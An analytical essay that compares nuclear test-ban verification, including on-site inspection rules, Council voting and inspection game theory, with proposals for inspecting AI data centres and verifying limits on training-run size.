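The optimists think governments could make secret training very risky. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, verifying rules on AI development in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem, for which they would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They are cautiously hopeful, but say it is unclear how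 effective the three would be. MIRI is more confident, and its announcement calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a distributed run secret.

Sceptics doubt that this can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the strongest version of their case to Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing". Governing it would then mean controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. According to the same paper, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. Koopmanschap and Barten make the narrower claim that monitors will lose the ability to rule out hidden sites as dangerous models come to need less computation, though they expect control of chip production and known sites to last longer.

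The two sides disagree partly because they have different sizes of run in mind. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for several months, while the sceptics are most convincing about smaller runs. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That is a fair warning against treating every imaginable hiding place as proof that verification is hopeless. But the sceptics' main point is about a trend, and a monitor who ignored it would be too optimistic within a few years.

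The many-conditions argument is convincing when applied to a company that wants to train a very large model in secret. Such a company would need so many chips, sites and employees that somebody would probably notice. A government could meet several of the conditions more easily, because it controls the territory and can choose people it trusts. The argument is weakest for a government that wants to train a model only slightly above MIRI's limit, since a smaller run needs fewer chips, sites and employees.

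Test-ban experts could also expect their argument to hold for decades, because the physics of cavities does not change. Monitors of AI would have to redo theirs every year or two, with new estimates of how many chips are missing and how many a dangerous run would need. Perhaps a million chips are now missing, more than xAI had at the end of 2025. Until governments carry out a first count and sharply reduce that number, the argument cannot support a claim that no large training run took place.

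## What can trigger an on-site inspection under the test ban?

Once the CTBT is in force, any member state with suspicious data from the IMS or its own instruments can request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. Inspections matter most for smaller events. The National Research Council cites a 2002 finding that monitors might need an inspection to confirm that an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear. The treaty doesn't limit the number of inspections a year, which governments argued over in the early 1960s.

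### Three inspections a year or seven

In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a system, based on seismometers and air sampling, for monitoring a complete test ban. Further research showed that underground tests would be harder to monitor than the experts had expected, as Corden recounts. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events on Soviet territory. The inspectors would also have had opportunities to spy. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven, according to Daley.

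A quota seemed necessary because earthquakes are so common. A right to inspect every ambiguous event could have kept American inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union for much of the year, but without any right to inspect, the United States would have had to take Soviet explanations on trust. A quota limited the opportunities for spying but left the Soviet Union unsure which events the Americans would inspect.

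Daley points out that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal and relied on national technical means, with no inspections.

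### How to use a scarce inspection

An inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events under a test ban, has to decide when to use each inspection. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models this decision as a game.

The simplest version has two periods and one inspection. The state can test once, in either period, or not at all, and it knows whether the inspector has already used the inspection. An inspection always catches a test in the same period. The inspector's payoff is +1 for a caught test, −1 for a missed one and 0 if there is no test. The state's payoff is the opposite.

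If the inspector uses the inspection in the first period and finds nothing, the state can safely test in the second, so the inspector ends up with −1. If the inspector waits and the state does not test, the inspector will inspect in the second period and the state will not test then either. The choices in the first period therefore give the inspector these payoffs:

| | State does not test in period 1 | State tests in period 1 |
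|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the state can predict the inspector's choice, it can test in the other period. The inspector should therefore choose at random, inspecting in the first period with a probability p that makes the state's two options equally good. If the state does not test in the first period, the inspector's expected payoff is −p. If it does, the expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting these equal gives:

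−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3

The inspector's expected payoff is then −1/3 whichever option the state chooses. A similar calculation shows that the state should test in the first period with probability 1/3. If both sides play this way, on average four games in nine end without a test, four with a missed test and one with a caught test. The inspector usually waits because an unused inspection deters a test in the second period.

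Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general formula, which Dresher had proved. With n events, m inspections and at most one test, the game's value to the inspector is:

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two events and one inspection, the formula again gives −1/3. The table shows the formula's results for the two quotas of 1963, with assumed numbers of ambiguous events.

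| Ambiguous events a year | Value with 3 inspections | Value with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| 20 | −0.72 | −0.37 |
| 100 | −0.94 | −0.86 |

A value of −1 would mean that the state could test without risk. With 10 ambiguous events, seven inspections would be far better than three. With 100, both quotas would be weak, and better seismology would help the inspector much more than extra inspections. Cutting the ambiguous events from 100 to 20 would improve the result with seven inspections from −0.86 to −0.37, while raising the quota from three to seven with 100 events would improve it only from −0.94 to −0.86.

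The model treats all events as equally suspicious, while a real inspector would start with the ones that looked most like explosions. It also assumes that inspections never miss a test or raise a false alarm, and that catching a violation early is no better than catching it late. Von Stengel lists later models that include inspection errors and the value of early detection. His own version allows several violations, and he finds that the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many the state is planning. This is useful because an inspector who did not inspect earlier events usually can't know whether the state has already tested.

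Dresher's payoffs also make the inspector better off catching a test than having no test at all, even though a caught test means that the treaty has failed to prevent one. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss. He also let the inspector announce the probability of an inspection in advance. The state cannot make a similar announcement, because it cannot openly say that it will break a treaty it has promised to obey.

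Suppose a caught test now gives the inspector −0.5 instead of +1, and the other payoffs stay the same. Without an announcement, the state tests in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2/3. If the inspector credibly announces a one-third chance of inspection in the first period, the state gains nothing by testing then. Von Stengel shows that in such a game the state obeys as long as the inspector has an inspection left. In this example, the inspector's expected payoff rises to −1/3, and the chance that the state tests at all falls from 7/9 to 1/3.

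The announcement works only if the state believes it. But once the inspector expects the state to obey in the first period, the inspector is tempted to save the inspection for the second. The inspector would therefore need a way to show that the choice is random.

### Who can request an inspection, and on what evidence

The CTBT sets no quota on inspections, so a state cannot wait for them to run out. The treaty limits them through rules on evidence, voting, area and time, and no state has to accept two at once (CTBTO, 2023). Sixty-day inspections held one after another would come to about six a year, close to the number the United States wanted in 1963.

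A state that suspects a violation should first try to resolve its concern through consultation "whenever possible", though it keeps the right to request an inspection straight away. It can ask the other government, which must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the CTBTO's director-general for information, or ask the Executive Council to obtain an answer, which should take no more than 96 hours. A good explanation, such as records of a mining explosion, could make an inspection unnecessary.

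Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, warn that formal consultation is very public and could be misused. They conclude from disputes under the chemical and biological weapons treaties that governments can build confidence more easily behind the scenes. They also note that the CTBT has no routine inspections. Every inspection would therefore be a challenge inspection, and the inspected government would know that another state suspected it.

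Any member state can request an inspection on the territory of any other, or in a place that belongs to no state, such as the open ocean. The request must rest on IMS data, on technical information from national technical means, or on both. The treaty accepts national evidence if the state gathered it in keeping with international law, although some governments had argued during the negotiations that such evidence should not count. The rule appears to exclude requests based only on rumours or an informer's report. It sets no minimum magnitude, so a state could request an inspection based on a signal far below the network's detection threshold.

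The request must give the event's estimated location, depth and time, with margins of error for the position and the time. It must also include a map of the proposed inspection area and all the data behind the request. These requirements protect the accused state against vague allegations, but Chalmers and Wingo point out that a government whose best evidence is secret may be unwilling to share it.

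### From request to inspection

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The director-general informs the suspected state |
| 24 hours after the request | The director-general sends the request to the Council and all member states |
| 72 hours after the director-general asks for an explanation | The suspected state replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Council votes, and the inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour |
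| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 72 hours after their arrival | They begin work in the inspection area |
| 25 days after approval | They send the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless a majority of the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The deadlines protect the evidence, some of which disappears quickly. If a state made its request on the day of the explosion and every step took as long as the rules allow, inspectors would start work nine days later. By then a little under 30 percent of any xenon-133 would be left, and almost no xenon-135. If the state spent a month on consultation first, only about half a percent of the xenon-133 would be left when inspectors started work.

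The voting rules make an inspection hard to start and hard to stop once it is under way. Starting one requires 30 votes in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all the Council's members vote within 72 hours to end it, so an abstention then has the same effect as a vote to continue. The rule for starting protects states against harassment, and the rule for continuing makes it harder for a state to end an inspection that is close to finding evidence.

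### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. In the first 25 days they can photograph the area, measure radioactivity, take samples of soil, water and gas, and set up seismometers to record aftershocks, which would help narrow the search. If the inspection continues, they can also use radar, magnetic and gravity measurements, and seismic surveys to look for an underground cavity or a zone of broken rock. A cavity or broken rock could show that an explosion took place, and radioactive material could show that it was nuclear. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote in the Council.

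Chalmers and Wingo consider it highly likely that an inspection would find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tonnes. But the inspectors have to search in the right place. The inspection area must be a single piece of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres. These limits stop a state from using one suspicious signal to search a whole region, but they also mean that the event must be located fairly accurately before the inspection. The CTBTO's two locations for the events of June 2020 are about 60 kilometres apart, so no single inspection could have covered both.

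Several other rules protect against spying. The team may have no more than 40 members in the country, except during drilling, and none may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state. The requesting state can propose an observer. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. The inspectors may fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, using only binoculars, cameras and equipment for finding their position. With the inspected state's consent, they can make further flights and also carry radiation detectors and infrared cameras on them.

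### What the inspected state may protect

A suspected test site may also contain secrets unrelated to testing. Under rules known as managed access, the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and limit measurements to checking whether relevant radioactive substances are present. Inspectors must normally wait until after the progress report to enter buildings, but they may pass through a building earlier if it contains the entrance to a mine or large cavern.

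The state can also declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, which is 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. Each site may cover no more than 4 square kilometres, which is large enough to include the entrance to a test tunnel. Inspectors can place their equipment up to the boundary and look at any open ground inside. If they can show they need to enter, the state must admit some of them, but it can negotiate the terms.

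The inspected state has the final say on access, so a government with something to hide could obstruct the inspection. It must not use managed access to conceal a violation, and when it restricts access it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The inspectors report to every member state how much access and cooperation they received. Obstruction might keep the physical evidence hidden, but other governments would probably see it as a sign of guilt.

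If the Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it must consider penalties for the requesting state. It can charge that state for the preparations, or temporarily suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council. The treaty sets no penalty for a reasonable request that does not uncover a test. This matters because innocent events far outnumber tests, so even careful governments will sometimes ask for an inspection of an earthquake.

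### Practice in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The CTBTO cannot carry out real inspections yet, but it has held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Chalmers and Wingo had expected the third in 2025.

The exercise in Namibia's Erongo region, scheduled from 10 October to 20 November, involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Its base was in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, put the search area at about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit, and the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars.

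While the exercise was still under way, Floyd, the CTBTO's head, described it in an interview with the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The organisers had written a scenario and planted objects for the inspectors to find, but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. The experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Floyd said the realism was useful because nobody can foresee everything when planning on paper.

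Such an exercise can show whether a team can search a large area within the rules. It shows less about how quickly the team could arrive. Xinhua reported that some of the equipment travelled by sea, which would normally take much longer than the six days a real team would have. Role-play also cannot show how a government would behave if it had really carried out a test, or how the Executive Council would vote if the accused country were a major power.

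### Could a vote block a justified inspection?

Critics of the voting rule can argue that politics might outweigh the evidence. An inspection cannot go ahead if 22 of the 51 members vote against the request, abstain or stay away. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote, so if both are members, 20 of the other 49 can block the inspection. An influential government might persuade that many allies and trading partners to abstain.

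Members might also hesitate if a violation seemed minor. Chalmers and Wingo expect governments may treat an accidental breach differently from a deliberate test. They cite declassified American intelligence documents about a very small Chinese nuclear experiment that went out of control in 1993. If something similar happened under the treaty, some members might prefer a quiet explanation to an inspection.

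Supporters can reply that without some check, any member could send inspectors to a rival's military sites whenever it liked. The rule also gives no state a veto, not even the five recognised nuclear powers. Even an unsuccessful request requires the suspected government to explain itself within three days, and every member state receives the request. If the Council rejects a request, governments can still act on their own evidence.

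Better technical knowledge among members could also make the vote less political. The National Research Council recommended that the United States support the CTBTO's training, partly because the expertise would help members agree on whether to authorise an inspection. A government with its own seismologists need not rely as much on an ally's account of the data.

The reply is convincing for a test of several kilotons, because many stations would record it and members would find it hard to justify blocking an inspection. It is weaker for ambiguous events, such as the one in June 2020 that independent seismologists could not identify, and inspections are most useful for these events. Some members might vote against an inspection for political reasons and others because they found the evidence too thin, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

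The vote also makes inspections a weaker deterrent. Suppose a request has a 60 percent chance of approval and an inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of a test. A state that expects a request after its test then faces only a 54 percent chance that inspectors will find the evidence. Better instruments could raise that figure to at most 60 percent. To raise it further, the accuser would have to win more votes on the Council.

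## What could trigger an inspection of a data centre?

No treaty provides for inspections of AI data centres, but researchers have published several proposals. Under MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, a suspicion would trigger an inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, would let unusual computing activity trigger one automatically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends trial inspections by a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which regularly inspects civilian nuclear sites. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors check randomly chosen chips.

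| Design | Who decides | Evidence needed beforehand | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's challenge inspections | The Executive Council, by consensus | "Credible information" | Access within 24 hours of the decision |
| Uppsala's automatic trigger | Nobody, once governments have set the trigger | An anomaly in the monitoring data | Not specified |
| Routine inspections like the IAEA's | The inspectorate | None | At the IAEA's average rate, a visit about every five months |
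| Shavit's random checks | A random draw | None | 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a run |

### Challenge inspections in MIRI's draft

Any party to MIRI's agreement could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. A whistleblower's report could be enough, though it apparently would not be under the CTBT. The agreement's technical staff could also report a suspicion to the Executive Council. A party could first ask the other government for an explanation, which that government would have to provide within five days.

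Once the Council approved an inspection, the accused government would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The Council's voting rule is the main weakness. The United States and China would at first be its only members and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The CTBT gives no single state a veto and requires a decision within 96 hours, while MIRI's article on inspections sets no deadline.

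A veto might not end the investigation, because both governments would also investigate with their own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, when a state refuses to cooperate, other governments can presume it has broken the rules. They suggest that an AI treaty could make refusal a violation in itself. But under MIRI's draft, a government that vetoed an inspection would be using a right the agreement gave it.

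In April 2026 MIRI also described random inspections by the United States and China. The draft's article on inspections provides only for inspections based on credible information.

### Do governments hesitate to accuse one another?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected state, and conclude that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse." This claim can be checked against the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took its challenge inspections. The convention has been in force since 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

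The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules favour the accuser. Under *Article IX*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. An abstention therefore helps the accuser, whereas under the CTBT it helps the accused. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, and the accused may have only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

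Nevertheless, no government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. A favourable voting rule is therefore not enough to make governments use the procedure. The record does not show that great-power protection is the reason. If it were the main reason, there should have been at least a few requests concerning states without a powerful protector.

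Governments also had alternatives. Over the previous decade the OPCW had sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and several other countries. Governments can also ask for an explanation, as France and others jointly did in March 2026 (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026)).

Some member states took the same milder step over Sudan after the Washington Post reported on videos, documents and messages that allegedly showed a secret stockpile of chlorine weapons. By 23 November 2026 they had formally asked for an explanation, and the OPCW had offered to help Sudan investigate, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

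The United States has also publicly accused China of a nuclear test. So governments are willing to accuse one another but avoid requesting formal challenge inspections, possibly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and appear to clear the accused. The Uppsala group is right that a treaty should not rely on such requests, even if its explanation is incomplete.

### An automatic trigger and its false alarms

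The Uppsala proposal would set up a worldwide monitoring network to collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing could start a challenge inspection without an accusation from any government. This goes further than the CTBT, under which only a member state can request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say how large an anomaly would have to be to trigger an inspection, and they list calibrating the trigger as future work.

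The main objection to an automatic trigger is that every false alarm would lead to an intrusive inspection. The best simulated power monitor would raise about 180 false alarms a year across 500 data centres if it met its target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day. If half of those sites were in one country, that country would face about 90 needless inspections a year, while MIRI's draft allows 20 of any kind. Staying within that limit would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 percent a day, and the monitors would probably miss more violations as a result.

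Supporters of an automatic trigger can reply that an inspection is less insulting when no government has made an accusation. Governments would also have to agree on the trigger's sensitivity before they knew whose data centre would set it off, instead of arguing about each case. This is an advantage, though each government could still press for a setting that suited its own data centres.

The objection is convincing if an anomaly automatically triggers an inspection. It is much weaker if an anomaly automatically triggers a request for an explanation, and inspectors visit only when the answer does not account for the readings. The inspectorate could also decide for itself when to act, as the IAEA did when it demanded a special inspection in North Korea based on intelligence from member states. Automatic triggers would be least useful for secret data centres, which would supply little data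 apart from their electricity use.

### Routine inspection

Routine inspections don't require an accusation or a vote. For the IAEA's routine inspections, which Krawec (2026) describes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, each nuclear facility lists all its material by type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing, then checks both against public sources and information from other governments. It reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

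An AI inspectorate could ask each data centre for a confidential list of its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec considers this hard at present because no international body has the power to demand one. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

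*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. Inspectors who visited data centres that rarely would need a reliable record of what the chips had done since the last visit.

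The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor sites between visits. Continuous monitoring under MIRI's draft could similarly include resident inspectors, cameras and power meters. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Checking chips at random

Inspectors do not have to check every chip to have a good chance of finding a violation. If b is the share of chips in breach and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

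P = 1 − (1 − b)^n

Suppose 1 percent of the chips are in breach and inspectors check 300. Each check has a 99 percent chance of missing the breach, so the chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip in breach. If only 0.1 percent were in breach, they would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of chips hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

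A clean sample of 300 would not rule out a substantial violation at a large company. One percent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit in about a month.

The formula assumes above all that every chip is on the inspectors' list. Inspectors can never draw an unlisted chip, and perhaps a million AI chips are unaccounted for today. The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a breach. If a check does so only half the time, the chance of detecting the breach in the example falls from 95 to 78 percent. The inspectors must draw their sample from the whole list, and the owner must not be able to predict or replace the chosen chips. If one compliant chip in 1,000 fails the check, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

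*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking the serial numbers of a random sample of exported chips to find out whether they are where their owners say they are. This could reveal a missing chip, but not a forbidden training run. Under the proposal for an IAEA-style agency, inspectors would check only the largest clusters, and could examine randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with their remote monitoring devices.

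In Shavit's more ambitious design, each chip would save a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. An inspector would later confirm the chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer would then have to produce records of a training run that led to the same weights, and the inspector could check those records by repeating parts of the run. Companies that did not want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral site.

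Shavit's formula for the number of checks over the length of a run is equivalent to:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − b × r)

Here b is the share of the owner's chips that the run would need, and r is the chance that a given one of those chips saved a fingerprint during a monitoring period. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, which makes r about 95 percent over 30 days. The table applies the formula to an owner of 100,000 H100s and a run lasting a year, with P set at 90 percent. The first row is a new calculation, and the others are Shavit's.

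| Run size in FLOP | Checks a year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's limit) | About 7,600 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | About 3,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | About 770 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | About 60 |

These figures apply to runs that go on to at least twice the size shown, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. Random checks are practical for very large runs, but a limit as low as MIRI's would require many more inspectors. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor runs of about 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. By the same calculation, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300.

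The design also needs chips that save fingerprints reliably and show signs of tampering, but many existing chips lack the necessary security features. The software that saves the fingerprints cannot easily distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling. Partly for this reason, Shavit would initially exempt some chips, and the results would not cover them.

### Could inspectors arrive in time?

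A nuclear explosion is over before anyone can request an inspection, but it leaves traces at the site, some of them lasting. A training run lasts longer, so inspectors could stop it midway. How much time they have depends on the number of chips and the run limit. These figures assume H100s at 40 percent utilisation:

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
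| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Under MIRI's draft, a government could take five days to explain itself and another day to open the site, on top of the time the Council needed to decide. Inspectors would therefore arrive too late to stop a run on 10,000 chips from passing a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They could still stop a run on 1,000 chips if somebody reported it within the first three weeks or so. This makes challenge inspections best suited to smaller, hidden clusters, while large clusters need continuous monitoring.

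If inspectors arrive after the run has finished, they may find the chips and some records, but Shavit notes that the developer can copy the finished weights without being detected. Searching vehicles at the gate would not stop a copy sent over a network. Proof of the violation could justify penalties, but it would not remove the model. To catch runs earlier, Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit on run size. Halving this threshold would roughly double the number of checks.

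### What to take from the test ban

The CTBT's fixed deadlines for explanations would work well for AI. The treaty gives a government 48 hours to answer another government's question, compared with five days in MIRI's draft and ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues concede that five days may be too long. With a run limit of 10^24 FLOP, the CTBT's deadline would be a better model.

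An AI treaty should also follow the CTBT by giving no single government a veto over inspections. MIRI could not simply copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused votes, because if the United States accused China, the Council would have no one left to vote. Either the Council would need more members, or each government would need the right to a fixed number of inspections without the other's permission. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year could become that number.

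The CTBT's complete reliance on challenge inspections is the part of the treaty least suited to AI. Seismometers abroad can detect a nuclear test, but the most useful evidence of training is inside the data centre. Judging by the chemical treaty's record, governments might also never request a challenge inspection. Verification at known sites should therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring and random checks, with challenge inspections reserved for suspected hidden sites.

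The CTBT's limit of one continuous search area would also work poorly for a run spread over many small sites. MIRI hopes that inspecting one such site could reveal its links to the others. If it did not, 20 inspections a year would cover very little of a network that MIRI estimates could have tens of thousands of sites.

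## Who decides that verification is good enough?

A government can use detection limits and inspection rules to estimate how likely it is to catch a violation. Officials and legislators must still judge whether that chance is high enough to justify signing a treaty, and in the history of the test ban they often drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Officials and scientists disagreed from the start about how far away an underground test could be detected. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test and the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that seismometers had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. But that recording contained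 many other signals of similar size within a single day (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*), so the new figure was doubtful too.

At the Geneva conference of experts in 1958, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations. It would have identified about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet Union estimated that this would leave about 20 events a year to inspect, while the United States estimated 100.

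The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has written a history of such disputes. In Daley's summary, she finds that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable opinion but does not settle what counts as adequate verification. Political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use genuine uncertainty strategically.

In the argument over decoupling, opponents of a test ban could assume favourable rock, successful digging and no leaks, and treat any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters could point to the difficulty of doing all this in secret and to the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither could use physics to determine how much risk to accept.

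### The Senate vote of 1999

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, when the treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Ten days earlier, The Washington Post had reported that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Russia was complying. That same week, two American scientific societies, one for geophysicists and one for seismologists, said in a joint statement that the monitoring system would meet the treaty's verification goals. They considered decoupling credible only for experienced nuclear states, and only up to a few kilotons.

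The CIA and the seismologists could both be right, because they were discussing explosions of different sizes. Senators who wanted monitors to catch every banned explosion could cite the CIA, while those who cared only about tests large enough to change the military balance could cite the seismologists. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms control treaties, had little confidence that the CTBT's verification and enforcement would stop other countries from testing, and he voted against the treaty.

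The opponents made the serious argument that a treaty that bans more than its monitors can detect may bind only the countries that intend to obey it. After the vote, the National Academy of Sciences judged monitoring by what a state could gain from the tests it could hide. This standard is more useful because better instruments can help to meet it, whereas no network could ever detect every explosion that the CTBT bans.

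Daley warns that some objections to an AI agreement will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". One way to recognise them is to ask the objector what detection threshold would be low enough. A figure gives engineers a target to work towards, but if no figure would do, the objection is to the treaty itself. Many senators in 1999 also believed that the United States might need to test again to keep its own weapons reliable, and a perfect monitoring network would not have changed their minds.

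The two-thirds rule made the standard even stricter, because verification had to satisfy the 67th senator, counting from the least demanding to the most.

### When evidence of compliance is also a secret

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a war. According to Daley, the conflict is worst when outside monitoring is not enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

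Vaynman and another colleague, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has few other uses, so a country can count a rival's silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are as visible as silos, but inspectors who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites are used for military work.

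Daley argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a set of records can also extract more secrets from them. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

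Suppose one government will sign only if monitors have an 80 percent chance of catching a banned run. The other will share electricity records, which give a 50 percent chance, but not chip logs, which would give 90 percent, so they cannot agree. Then new software raises the chance from electricity records alone to 80 percent, and a deal becomes possible. But if the same software also reveals when the second government's military is using its chips, that government may withdraw the electricity records. The result depends on whether the software improves detection more than it improves spying.

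Daley gives historical examples of the separate steps, but no case in which better monitoring itself prevented an agreement. In test-ban negotiations, better monitoring mostly helped agreement, because fewer events needed an inspection as seismologists learned to identify more earthquakes from a distance. But a seismic record contains little that a government needs to hide apart from the explosion, whereas the records of an AI data centre contain much more, so Daley's warning is more plausible for AI.

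### The optimistic answer

Harack and colleagues took this conflict into account in their 2025 Oxford report. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They also assumed that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They still expected rules on data-centre computing to be verifiable after five years of serious effort, though not today.

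Under one proposed scheme, governments would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. There, software that both sides had agreed on would examine one side's confidential records and release only the result. As an article in Lawfare describes the principle, one party runs a program on its private data, and the other can confirm that it used the right program and the right data without seeing the data.

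If this worked, it would break the loop at its first step, because a government could prove compliance without handing over its records. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what a single exchange reveals. But a rival could still learn how often a laboratory runs experiments from a long series of harmless answers, especially by combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. It could also store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks, but only in six narrow tasks, which together cover far less than a whole treaty would.

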